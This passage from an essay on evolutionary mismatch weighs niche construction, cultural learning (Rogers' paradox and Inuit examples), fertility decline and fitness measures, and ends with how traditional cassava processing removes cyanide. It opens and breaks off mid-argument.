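That figure is the median size of the estimates regardless of their direction, so random error inflates it. If there were no selection in any of the studies and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, half of the estimates would still be larger than 0.067 in either direction. If the true median were 0.08, the 25 generations would become 50, or about 1,000 years.

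Selection must also keep acting in the same direction. In *It's about time* (2009), Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson collected studies that had measured selection repeatedly in the same wild populations, and concluded that its strength and direction often changed from year to year. Morrissey and Hadfield reanalysed the data in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent* (2012) and, after allowing for sampling error, found little evidence that selection fluctuated so much.

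The disagreement matters for the estimate. If selection of equal strength favoured larger values in 60 per cent of generations and smaller values in the other 40 per cent, a trait would change at a fifth of the speed it would under selection in a constant direction. A shift of one standard deviation would then take 125 generations, or 2,500 years. Morrissey and Hadfield's result makes such reversals less likely for wild animals and plants over short periods. It is weaker evidence about humans over 25 generations because humans keep changing their surroundings, as niche construction theorists emphasise.

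Laland and Brown also answer the argument that complex mental mechanisms must evolve slowly. They point out that some of the traits that respond fastest to selection are complex and depend on many genes, and that a small change in a gene, or in the DNA that regulates it, can greatly alter how a complex trait works. But Tooby and Cosmides denied that selection can quickly build a new mechanism, and neither point shows that it can.

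### Whether niche construction is a separate process

Many evolutionary biologists accept the examples but reject the claim that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. *The Niche Construction Perspective: A Critical Appraisal* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which Laland wrote with four sceptics, sets out the dispute. The sceptics define evolution as a change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population, and recognise four processes that cause it: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. On this view, clearing a forest for farming alters the conditions in which selection acts, as a change in the climate does, but neither is an evolutionary process.

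Laland replies that organisms, unlike the climate, change their surroundings in consistent directions because their genes and learning guide what they do. A second difference is that the size of the change depends on how many organisms take part, often over many generations, which produces the delays in the models. He would count anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution as an evolutionary process.

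Richard Dawkins had been blunter in 2004, writing that the phrase niche construction "should be abandoned forthwith". His own term, the extended phenotype, covers effects that genes have outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. As Laland, Kendal and Brown describe his position, a dam matters to evolution because it helps or hinders the genes for building dams, so past selection on those genes already explains the dam. Laland, Matthews and Feldman answer that a dam also changes the selection on other traits, including beavers' social behaviour and vulnerability to disease, and may do so long after its builders have died. Human practices such as dairying fit Dawkins's account even less well, because there are no genes for them.

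These are good replies to Dawkins, but they don't show that biology needs a new theory. Laland and the sceptics agree that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle. Laland values it for directing attention to neglected subjects, such as ecological inheritance. The sceptics respond that any new approach could do that by choosing a subject nobody had studied. This dispute hardly affects the question of mismatch, since sewers prevent typhoid however biologists classify their construction.

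The breadth of the definition is a more serious problem. Niche construction includes every change an organism makes to its surroundings, even the layer of warm air around a mammal and the chemicals that a corpse releases into the soil. The sceptics find it inconsistent to define the subject so widely and then say that biologists have neglected it. In 2021 the archaeologist Robert Spengler objected that the definition covers all human culture. If so, attributing a cultural change to niche construction explains little, because any cultural practice would qualify.

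Proponents defend the broad definition because minor activities can have major effects. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside limestone, turning roughly a ton of rock per hectare into soil each year. Laland, Matthews and Feldman also adopt a stricter test. An organism must significantly alter its environment, and the alteration must affect selection on some population. To show that niche construction caused evolution, researchers must also find that the population evolved in response.

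Counteractive construction is hard to test this way because it prevents evolution. If sewers removed the selection for resistance to typhoid, resistance should not have spread. But it would also not have spread noticeably if people were still dying of typhoid and selection was slow. To distinguish a solved problem from an adaptive lag, researchers have to measure how much harm people still suffer.

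### Whether what people build suits them

Laland and Brown's conclusion depends on the inference that if people built an environment, it suits them. The sceptics doubt that this kind of inference is sound for any organism. For example, parasites that compete inside the same host may use it up so fast that they kill it sooner. Laland answers that organisms could not survive by acting at random on their surroundings, so selection or learning should remove most behaviour that harms the organism itself. He claims only that organisms typically benefit in the short term, since effects that build up over generations can become harmful.

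The 2001 model contains cases in which this safeguard fails. In one, people who follow a practice have a fitness of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for those who don't. But children of mixed couples prefer the alternative and adopt the practice only a quarter of the time, so the practice dies out. The model shows that natural selection can fail to remove harmful practices that people learn, but not how often this happens.

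The safeguard also works only as far as people want what is good for them, because they build what they want. Clothes and fires are persuasive examples because people's preferences about temperature closely match their needs, and a room that feels pleasant is rarely cold enough to kill. The taste for sugar is a poor guide to what is good for people, and Laland and Brown treat it as an exception. But a confectioner who adds sugar is building to suit people in the same sense as an architect who adds heating, so the first reason cannot predict which inventions will be good for people.

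A change may also benefit some people and harm others. Laland and Brown say that human construction typically has immediate fitness benefits for the builders and their customers. Their example is logging, which enriches companies and provides other people with wooden houses. Wealth and comfort are not the same as fitness, though, and some of the harm falls on others. A yam farmer who clears a patch of forest keeps the whole crop, but the mosquitoes also bite the neighbours. Each farmer may therefore gain by clearing more land even if the village as a whole loses.

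Laland and Brown's only overall measure of whether helpful inventions outweigh harmful ones is the growth of the human population. Their case therefore relies heavily on people repairing the harm they cause, which requires somebody to notice the harm, trace it to its cause and gain by removing it. Scientists did not establish that mosquitoes carry malaria until the 1890s, so for most of their history the yam farmers had little reason to connect their clearings with the disease.

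## The cultural adaptation case: traditions can change faster than genes

If the theory of cultural adaptation is right, farmers who don't know that their clearings spread malaria may still fix the problem by copying neighbours who are doing better.

The first evidence for the theory is the range of habitats people live in. Modern humans left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago they occupied almost every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania, a wider range than any other land vertebrate. Boyd and colleagues think local genetic change played only a small part in this spread. Migrants from the tropics survived the cold because they learned to make tailored clothes and well-built shelters. Boyd and colleagues therefore say that humans occupy a "cultural niche", in which people depend on know-how that earlier generations accumulated.

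### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

The Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic lived through winters that averaged −25 to −35 °C. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and stitched waterproof boots with needles finer than the thread. The air inside their snow houses could reach 10 to 20 °C. They burned seal fat in soapstone lamps because they had no trees for fuel. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any newcomer could work all this out in time to survive.

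In 1846, ice trapped the ships of Sir John Franklin's British expedition at King William Island. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that the whole crew of 129 died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, although the region had supported Inuit families for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew. The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men, because the Inuit lived there in small groups, and 129 people in one place might have starved even with Inuit skills.

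The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but didn't know how to make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish, and their population declined. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the lost tools. The Polar Inuit immediately adopted the tools, and their population grew. They had lost the knowledge without any change in their environment or their need for the tools, although an epidemic can also leave too few people to experiment.

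### Whom people copy

Copying successful people can improve a technique even if nobody understands why it works. Boyd and colleagues imagine a hunter whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has differently plaited sinew. The hunter copies all three features, although only the plait matters, and gets a better bow. If he also copies a feature of the bow used by the best hunter in the next community, he may end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

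A practice spreads faster when its effect on success is clearer. Suppose each learner looks at two people and copies the more successful one. If a new practice raises success by one standard deviation, it spreads from 1 per cent of the population to half in 11 rounds of copying. If it raises success by only a tenth as much, luck mostly hides the benefit, and the same spread takes about 83 rounds.

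A round of copying can be much shorter than a generation. People copy friends and strangers as well as parents. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) point out in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* that people can also abandon a practice and take it up again within one lifetime. If hunters reconsidered their bows every year, the 11 rounds would take 11 years. A gene that spread at the same rate per generation would take 220 years, assuming 20-year generations.

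People also copy the majority. This is sensible when most people are already right, and it protects good traditions, but it also holds back good inventions. Suppose each learner asks three people and does what most of them do. If 70 per cent of the population follow the better practice, 78 per cent of learners will adopt it. If only 1 per cent follow it, 0.03 per cent of learners will.

Copying also lets small improvements accumulate. About half of all small random changes to a reasonably good bow will improve it, whereas large changes rarely do. A hunter who copies can start from the best bow that earlier hunters made, whereas one who could not copy would have to start from a crude design, and his improvements would be lost when he died.

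Hunters in West Greenland developed the kayak keel after they acquired guns and found that a kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to his stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where the plates steadied the kayak well enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years, about two generations, hunters refined the plate into the modern keel.

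### The limit on copying

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying need not benefit a population, even though it takes less effort than working things out. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which either learns for itself how to behave or copies a random member of the previous generation. Natural selection favours whichever kind of learner does better.

The online tutorial *Model 18* presents a simplified version of his model in which any change in the environment makes all old behaviour wrong. Suppose correct behaviour has a payoff of 10 and wrong behaviour a payoff of 0. Learning alone always finds the correct behaviour but reduces the payoff by 3, to 7. Copying doesn't reduce the payoff. The environment changes with probability u per generation.

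The first copier in a population of individual learners copies someone who was right a generation ago. Her behaviour still works unless the environment has changed since, so her expected payoff is 10(1 − u). Copying can spread only if this is more than 7, which requires u to be below 0.3.

Suppose u is 0.1. The first copiers average 9, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. If p is the share of copiers in the population, their average payoff is:

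10(1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

This falls to 8.2 when half the population copies and to 7 when about 74 per cent does. Copying then no longer has an advantage, and the population settles at about 26 per cent individual learners, with the average copier's information nearly four generations old.

People now average 7, the same as if everyone learned alone. Only 78 per cent of them behave correctly, compared with 100 per cent before, and what they save on learning just makes up for their mistakes. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox, because it seems to conflict with the success of human culture.

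Blind copying also does little to help a population keep up with change. Rogers calculated that environmental changes would have to be about 162 generations apart, or nearly 4,700 years for humans, for nine-tenths of a population to copy while behaviour still matched the environment closely (a correlation of 0.9). Genes could often keep up with change that slow, and Rogers noted that if change is slow enough, selection favours inborn behaviour over any kind of learning.

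Copying can even make a population worse off. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied their neighbours and had offspring that settled nearby, copying sometimes spread even though it reduced average fitness below that of individual learners. In other conditions, copying raised average fitness.

### How copying can raise the average

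Rogers listed what his model left out, and he did not conclude that human culture is useless. The snerdwumps in the model don't prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, don't improve what they copy, and don't consider how good their own information is before copying.

Critical learning supplies some of what is missing. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda 2007) models individuals who copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, critical learners earn 10 in the nine generations out of ten when copying works, and 7 in the tenth, when everyone learns alone. They average 9.7, compared with 7 for individual learners.

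The gain from critical learning is larger when problems are hard. If learning alone succeeded only half the time, individual learners would average 2 and critical learners about 8.5, because they could copy a lucky discovery after the discoverer died. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning fails mainly when people copy very inaccurately, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

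Boyd and colleagues describe another way to combine the two kinds of learning. A hunter who happens to see how the colour of sea ice relates to its strength on a windy day should learn from what he saw, while hunters who had no such chance should copy others. In their models, selection can lead most people to copy most of the time and still raise average fitness.

### What fast correction requires

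Critical learners have to recognise failure, and the models of Rendell and colleagues assume that they can. In the worked case, critical learners average 8.8 if they notice half of their failures, but only 5.1 if they notice a tenth. They must notice about one in five to match people who learn alone. Some failures are harder to notice than others. A hunter can soon tell that a bow is weak, but the harm from smoking can take decades to appear.

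People also need alternatives to compare. The Polar Inuit had lost the kayak and could not relearn how to make it by copying until someone arrived who still made kayaks. If everyone follows the majority, a population can lose its alternatives before anyone learns whether they are better.

Finally, some of the people whom others copy must have found something better. *Dual Inheritance Theory* draws on many studies of how innovations spread and reports that respected, well-connected local people strongly influence whether others adopt them. Their influence speeds up correction if they adopt the better practice early and slows it down if they keep the old one. Their prestige may also have nothing to do with the practice. Boyd and colleagues question how much the basketball player Michael Jordan knows about the underwear he advertised.

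### Reasoning as the rival explanation

Steven Pinker attributes human success mostly to reasoning. In his account, humans occupy a "cognitive niche". They form mental models of cause and effect, use them to invent tools, traps and medicines, and correct their mistakes within a lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby likewise argue that humans have an "improvisational intelligence" that can solve problems their ancestors never met. With Clark Barrett, they also argue that learning from others spreads the effort of each discovery over everyone who uses it.

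Boyd and colleagues reply that, as Rogers showed, saving effort by copying does not by itself help a population. This answers the point about effort well, but it doesn't count against reasoning in general. People who understand why a bow works can more easily tell when a copied design has failed, and critical learning depends on this ability. Pinker could also cite the kayak keel, since Reimer started from a problem and borrowed a mechanism that seemed likely to solve it. But Reimer did not foresee the solution that worked, which came from bad copies of his rudder.

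The theories make different predictions about what users know. If a practice spreads because people pass on the reasons for it, its users should be able to give those reasons. In Fiji, taboos reduce poisoning by stopping pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating fish that often contain toxins. The women share the taboos but explain them quite differently, and they seem to learn the taboos from prestigious women. This supports Boyd and colleagues' account of how the taboos persist. It is weaker evidence about how the taboos began, because somebody may once have noticed that certain fish made women ill, and people may have kept the rule after forgetting the reason.

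In experiments, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the visibly unnecessary steps, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them. So children copy first and may understand later, but this evidence is limited too, because it doesn't show that adults improve their tools without reasoning. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, argue more generally that the emphasis on copying has distracted researchers from other mechanisms of cultural change.

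It is reasonable to think that copying preserves more knowledge than any individual could discover, and that reasoning helps people notice when some of it is wrong. People who follow a practice without knowing its purpose may not know which steps they can safely change. This matters most for practices such as cassava processing, where a mistake can leave poison in the food.

### What cultural selection favours

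In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that culture produces solutions cleverer than the people who use them. Clarke and Heyes (2017), reviewing the book in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, object that this theory leaves its selection process vague. They ask why people should copy well-designed practices more often than bad ones. If people recognise good design, their intelligence partly explains why good practices spread. Otherwise, selection may favour whatever spreads most easily.

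Clarke and Heyes suggest a possible answer, which is that people may copy the old or the prestigious, who may happen to use better tools. But an old hunter's tools may be good because he spent years improving them by trial and error, in which case individual learning largely explains their quality. Copying the successful is a better answer when success is easy to see, because a learner can judge how far a bow shoots without judging its design. The objection remains strong when the benefits are hidden or delayed.

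They also want theorists to say what is being selected, whether a single tool or a whole package of customs such as a religion. The answer affects what happens to genes, because a group that spreads its customs by killing and replacing its neighbours spreads its genes too, but one that converts them does not. *Cultural evolution (2024)* cites a survey in which some members of the Cultural Evolution Society raised a similar concern, that researchers use terms such as "culture" and "social learning" too loosely to test them properly.

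Copying habits may themselves be cultural. Clarke and Heyes note that many animals copy the old, the successful or the majority, and that ordinary attention may explain this, since a crowd is hard to overlook. They also cite a study of more than 100 infants that found no sign of imitation in the first nine weeks of life. Scott-Phillips (2022) similarly notes that people can be prone to copy in certain ways without having evolved to do so. If people learn how to copy, a society could teach its children to copy more critically without waiting for genetic change.

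A practice can work well without raising fitness. Clarke and Heyes's example is the contraceptive pill, which works very well and reduces the number of descendants. This complicates Waring and Wood's (2025) claim in *BioScience* that culture is overtaking genes as the main route of human adaptation. People plausibly now solve most new problems by cultural means, but the share of behaviour they learn from others is a poor measure of how much they benefit. In Rogers's model, about three-quarters of the population copy others, yet the average payoff doesn't change.

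### How harmful traditions spread

Boyd and colleagues regard harmful traditions as a side effect of the habits that make culture useful. People who follow local practice even against their own judgement acquire skills they could never have invented, but they also pick up any common belief or practice that isn't obviously false or harmful.

Small biases can make bad ideas common. In laboratory experiments where people pass information along a chain, a bias too weak to detect in any one person can greatly change the final version. If one learner in fifty replaces an accurate belief with a more memorable false one, and nobody switches back, more than half of the chains will carry the false belief after 35 steps. Boyd and colleagues cite the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who attributes the popularity of ghost stories to biases of this general kind.

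Copying prestigious people can also do harm. If people admire those who take the greatest risks or make the greatest sacrifices, each generation may try to outdo the last. Boyd and colleagues suggest this may explain why people risk their lives on icy mountains or seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion. A celibate teacher has no children but may have hundreds of pupils. Because the teacher is successful by local standards, copying successful people won't remove the practice.

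A practice can also become common because few people give it up. Strimling and colleagues argue that the spread of a cultural trait depends on how long people keep it as well as how readily they adopt it. If 2 per cent of non-users take up a practice each year and 1 per cent of users drop it, two-thirds of the population will eventually follow it. Addictive habits such as smoking are hard to give up, which helps them spread whether or not they benefit their users.

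## What counts as being well adapted: population growth, fertility or health

Judging whether a practice such as smoking benefits people requires deciding what to measure. Laland and Brown chose population growth. They give three theoretical reasons for expecting little adaptive lag, and support them with what they call an "overwhelmingly compelling" fact, the growth of the human population.

Many evolutionary psychologists hold that human minds are adapted to the Pleistocene, yet the human population grew rapidly only after the Pleistocene ended. Laland and Brown find it puzzling that people should begin to thrive as soon as they left the environment they were adapted to. The growth came with the parts of modern life that least resemble the Pleistocene, not from foragers spreading. Laland and Brown conclude that people's behaviour should be as adaptive in an industrial city as in a band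 of hunter-gatherers.

This argument refutes the most extreme version of mismatch, since people can survive and breed in modern conditions. But rapid growth may show only that something has stopped holding a population back. Rabbits multiplied enormously after settlers released them in Australia, where none of their ancestors had lived. Longman and Shaw report that human populations before farming probably grew very slowly because local booms ended in busts. Famine can keep a population of foragers small even if their bodies are well suited to foraging. Farming could feed more people, so populations could grow even if their bodies were less suited to farming.

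The growth was also slower, on average, than the word "explosion" suggests. If 5 million people were alive when farming began, which is a rough guess, reaching today's 8.2 billion required average growth of only about 1.2 per cent per 20-year generation. Farming and industry could therefore have done a great deal of harm, as long as they added slightly more births or survivors than they took away.

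### Absolute and relative fitness

Population growth measures absolute fitness, the number of descendants people leave. Selection depends on relative fitness, how many descendants the carriers of one variant leave compared with carriers of another. Laland and Brown recognise the difference, but answer that growth rates can be compared, and that modern practices have not reduced fitness in either sense unless Pleistocene foragers multiplied faster than farmers did.

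Population growth is a fair way to compare farming with foraging, but it doesn't measure adaptive lag. Suppose a population with ideal traits would grow by half each generation. In Lynch and Lande's model, with the values used earlier, a lag of 0.42 standard deviations would barely slow it. Growth would stop only when the lag reached about 4.2 standard deviations, so a population can have a large lag and still grow.

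### Early farmers

Skeletal studies suggest that early farmers were often shorter than the foragers before them and had more signs of disease and poor nutrition. Longman and Shaw cite a 1991 paper by George Armelagos, Alan Goodman and Kenneth Jacobs whose title describes "population growth during a period of declining health". Longman and Shaw also report the suggestion that farming spread because it promoted reproduction.

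A calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose each forager woman who reached adulthood had five children, and 40 per cent of them survived to become adults. Two adults would replace each couple, so the population would stay the same size. If farmers had six children and only 36 per cent survived, a larger share of children would die, but the population would grow by 8 per cent each generation and double in about 180 years. Farmers may have had more children because they no longer had to carry infants between camps and could wean them earlier on soft cereals.

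The skeletons are difficult to interpret, though. Disease takes time to mark bone, so someone who died quickly of an infection may look healthier than someone who survived it for years. In a growing population more of the dead are young, so lives can seem to have become shorter even if the risk of dying at each age hasn't changed. Farmers who migrated into a region may also have been shorter than the local foragers for genetic reasons. These problems weaken the evidence that health declined, but they don't make population growth a good measure of health.

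Population growth in a single place is even less informative. Manchester's population increased sixfold between 1771 and 1831, largely because people moved there from the countryside. Longman and Shaw report that illness and death rates generally rose during industrialisation and did not improve until the early twentieth century.

### Harm after the childbearing years

Falling child mortality can make a population grow while its older members suffer more disease. Suppose 60 of every 100 children once reached adulthood and 99 do now. With the same number of births per woman, the next generation of adults will be 65 per cent larger. If a new disease then kills half of these adults at 65, they will still have had the same number of children.

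Selection does little to prevent such diseases. Amatori describes Peter Medawar's explanation that harmful mutations can accumulate if they act late in life, because most ancestral people died before the harm appeared. Thomas Kirkwood added that energy spent on raising offspring cannot be used to repair the body. Selection still has some effect in old age, since grandparents who help to raise children can have more descendants.

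According to Amatori, some hunter-gatherers lived into their sixties or seventies and aged much as people do now, but hygiene, vaccination, antibiotics and safer childbirth have allowed many more people to reach those ages. People in a country can live longer and have more chronic illness at the same time, so even health is not a single measure.

### Fertility below replacement

In 2006 Laland and Brown wrote that no decline in human numbers was "expected for the foreseeable future." In its 2024 projections, summarised in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slowly to 10.2 billion by 2100. A decade earlier the UN had put the chance of a peak this century at only about 30 per cent, according to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

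Fertility can fall below replacement level long before a population starts to shrink. Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman where few children die, and slightly more where many do. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports from UN figures that 131 of 237 countries and areas are below 2.1, and that about 68 per cent of the world's people live in them. Many of these populations are still growing because large generations born decades ago are now having children, and older people are living longer.

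Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a newer and lower estimate by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They calculate that women worldwide now have at most 2.19 children on average, compared with a global replacement rate of about 2.20, a difference within measurement error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, close to the UN's low projection. The UN cut its own forecast for 2100 from 11.21 billion in 2015 to 10.18 billion in 2024. Both forecasts are uncertain because they depend on how many children people will want decades from now.

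Fertility is also declining outside rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give a rate of 0.87 for Thailand in 2025, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.51 for Mexico. If Thailand's rate lasted, every 100 people would be followed by about 41 in the next generation and 17 in the one after that. The rate may exaggerate the decline, however, because it counts births in a single year and drops temporarily when women postpone having children.

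Laland and Brown also pointed out that populations with low birth and death rates were stable or changing only slightly, and said that seriously maladaptive behaviour should cause substantial declines. The UN now projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. That would be the kind of decline Laland and Brown expected from seriously maladaptive behaviour.

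### Why people have fewer children

Contraception creates a reward mismatch, because the pleasure of sex no longer leads reliably to children. But this explains how people keep their families small better than it explains why they want small families. Perhaps selection gave people a desire for sex and a love of the babies they already had, with no strong wish for a particular number of children. That is plausible but hard to test, since it concerns what ancestral people wanted.

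Laland and Brown argued that nobody had shown that contraception generally breaks the link between adaptive behaviour and reproductive success, although they acknowledged exceptions. They added that researchers could use other measures, such as material wealth. But people may become richer partly by having fewer children, so wealth cannot be a proxy for fitness here.

A preference for small families can also spread as a tradition. Suppose adults with this preference raise half as many children as everyone else, and all children start with their parents' preference. While the preference is rare, the share of people who hold it will still grow if each adult with the preference persuades, on average, more than one child from another family to share it. Laland and Brown cite models of this general kind, including one that links education to the social transmission of contraceptive use.

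Parents may also be responding to costs. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms or smartphones can explain the worldwide fall in fertility on its own. They speculate that modern societies make larger families increasingly expensive while making it easier to remain childless. Long education, demanding careers and high expectations of parents add to the expense.

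Having fewer children to invest more in each could raise fitness if it produced more grandchildren. But where nearly all children survive, a couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if each of the two has, on average, twice as many children as each of the four. That is unlikely to happen often where one or two children is the norm.

These explanations are compatible, since costs can lead people to want small families, contraception can let them limit births, and copying can spread the preference. On any of them, many people have fewer children than they could raise. Laland and Brown's expectation that behaviour is normally adaptive therefore looks wrong for family size, at least if adaptive means good for fitness. These people may still be healthier and happier than they would be with more children.

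Selection might eventually reverse the decline. Suppose 10 per cent of women inherit an inclination to have three children, and everyone else has one. If children always inherited the inclination, the share of women with it would rise to 25, 50 and then 75 per cent over three generations. The population would meanwhile fall to 45 per cent of its original size before recovering. Real preferences are much less strictly inherited, so the recovery would take longer. Women with the inclination would have higher relative fitness throughout, even while the population shrank.

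### Whether industrial conditions impair reproduction

Longman and Shaw argue in *Biological Reviews* that some of the decline in births is biological. They accept that education, careers, changing norms and contraception reduce births, but think that pollution contributes too. They reason that only eight or nine generations have lived since the Industrial Revolution began, too few for genetic change to reveal how industrialization affects fitness, so they examine functions that survival and reproduction depend on.

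They report that global sperm concentration fell by 51.6 per cent between 1973 and 2018, and link this to rising air pollution. Two trends over the same decades are weak evidence that one caused the other, especially as the air in many rich countries became cleaner during that time. There is better evidence in a meta-analysis linking air pollution to fewer and less mobile sperm, and in a review of 20 studies linking two classes of insecticide to lower sperm concentration. The evidence on microplastics is less developed, and a recent review called for larger studies.

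Damage to sperm matters to anyone who wants children, but it lowers the birth rate only if it prevents or delays births that would otherwise have happened. Longman and Shaw cite evidence more closely tied to births, namely research linking air pollution to miscarriage and a study in which conception rates were 29 per cent lower among highly stressed women. To estimate how much of the fall in fertility is biological, researchers would need to compare couples trying to conceive in more and less polluted places. There is a reasonable case for some impairment, but only a weak one that it explains much of the worldwide decline.

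The evidence on immunity is mixed. A study of 345,143 Dutch residents found more infections in neighbourhoods with less greenery. In China, greener areas had less dysentery but more tuberculosis and malaria. An experiment that found stronger immune activity after exposure to chemicals from trees had only 12 participants. Comparing neighbourhoods within an industrial country also leaves out most of what industry changed, because people in all the neighbourhoods usually have clean water and vaccines.

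Longman and Shaw cite a study of about 2,600 children in Barcelona, in which attention and similar skills developed less well in neighbourhoods with less greenery. In experiments, adults' mental performance was worse after walking for just under an hour in a city than after walking in a forest. We can infer little about fitness from these results. Longman and Shaw also note that people with higher cognitive ability now tend to have fewer children, mainly because they spend longer in education and start families later.

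Studies of physical function find that urban children are often weaker and have less endurance than rural children, but some of these studies control poorly for other differences between the two groups. *Outpaced by industry* (2026), which Shaw co-wrote, also concludes that industrial environments reduce endurance. The connection with reproductive fitness is uncertain. Muscular men have more children in societies without widespread contraception, but this need not be true elsewhere.

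Longman and Shaw acknowledge that high-quality, reproducible studies are scarce, and they want experiments to last days rather than minutes. Their evidence is stronger for harm to health than for loss of fitness. To show that industry has reduced fitness overall, they would also have to weigh these impairments against the many children who now survive.

The verdict on the people alive today depends on the measure:

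| Measure | Present world population | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total numbers | Still growing, with a peak expected between the 2050s and the 2080s | Well adapted so far |
| Births per woman | Close to replacement and falling | Barely replacing themselves |
| Relative fitness | People who choose small families usually leave fewer descendants | Adaptive lag, if the desire for children is partly heritable |
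| Survival to adulthood | Much higher than before modern hygiene and medicine | Well adapted |
| Health in later life | More chronic disease, partly because more people grow old | Possibly mismatched, depending on comparisons at the same age |

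## Cassava: can a tradition remove a danger its users do not understand?

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that more than 750 million people eat as a staple. It grows on poor soil and withstands drought, so it can feed large populations where other crops fail. The root releases cyanide, so whether it is good for their health depends on how it is prepared. McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, describe it as the only staple crop that can kill people who prepare it wrongly.

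People in the Amazon domesticated cassava, probably more than 8,000 years ago, and farmers in much of the region mainly grow its more poisonous varieties. Yet nobody has observed cases there of the paralysis that cassava causes in parts of Africa. Henrich argues that Amazonian cooks stay healthy because they follow an inherited recipe on faith, without knowing what each step does. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, reply that the food may simply taste better that way.

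### How cassava releases cyanide

The main toxic compound in cassava is linamarin, a sugar joined to a group that contains cyanide. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, linamarin makes up 95 per cent of the root's cyanide-bearing glucosides, and a closely related compound makes up the rest. Inside a living cell, linamarin stays apart from linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down. Grating, pounding or chewing ruptures the cells and mixes the two. The enzyme converts linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, which splits into acetone and hydrogen cyanide.

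Hydrogen cyanide is the actual poison, but it is the easiest of these compounds to remove because it evaporates readily and dissolves in water. Cooks therefore make cassava safe by getting it to release its cyanide before anyone eats it.

Boiling whole roots destroys the enzyme that releases cyanide from linamarin but leaves the linamarin intact, and bacteria in the human gut have similar enzymes that can release the cyanide after the meal. Only "sweet" varieties, which contain less than 100 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root, are safe when simply boiled. "Bitter" varieties contain more, sometimes over 500 milligrams.

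Soaking lets bacteria and fungi soften the root and break open its cells, and some of the cyanide dissolves in the water. Pressing grated pulp squeezes out more. Leaving damp pulp to stand gives the enzyme more time to release hydrogen cyanide, and boiling or toasting at the end drives it off.

*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports cyanide levels during the making of two kinds of Brazilian flour. For the first, the fresh root contained 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, counting all its forms. Grinding reduced this only to 149, presumably because it breaks up linamarin without removing the products. Pressing reduced it to 68 and roasting to 5. The second kind starts with soaked roots, in which the level fell from 321 to 297 over the first day and only later to 64.

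The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured cyanide in the food of the Tukanoans, who live in the north-west Amazon. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The starch and fibre stand for two more days before the women bake them into bread. Dufour found less cyanide after each stage. In total, Amazonian methods typically removed 97 to 99 per cent of it.

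### Henrich's case for faith in the recipe

The University of Notre Dame's online lesson *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's argument. The early steps of processing remove the bitterness and the risk of vomiting and diarrhoea soon after a meal. Chronic poisoning, which can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis, appears only after years of eating cassava that tastes fine. A girl learning the recipe will rarely have seen anyone with these illnesses, because the recipe works. Even if they were common, she would have little reason to blame cassava.

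Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing cassava. Henrich imagines a mother who decides the purpose of this work is to remove the bitter taste and finds she can do this in fewer steps. She gains time for her children, but years later her family falls ill. He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

Henrich says that boiling bitter cassava prevents the immediate symptoms, but McKey and colleagues say that simple cooking does not reduce the risk of poisoning. Taste should also give some warning. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues (2004), in *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, found that more bitter roots tend to contain more of the toxic glucosides. A mother who only boiled her roots might discover her mistake within hours. Henrich's argument is stronger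 for a mother who grates, washes and bakes the roots but skips the two days of standing, because her bread might contain too little cyanide to taste bitter or make anyone ill that day.

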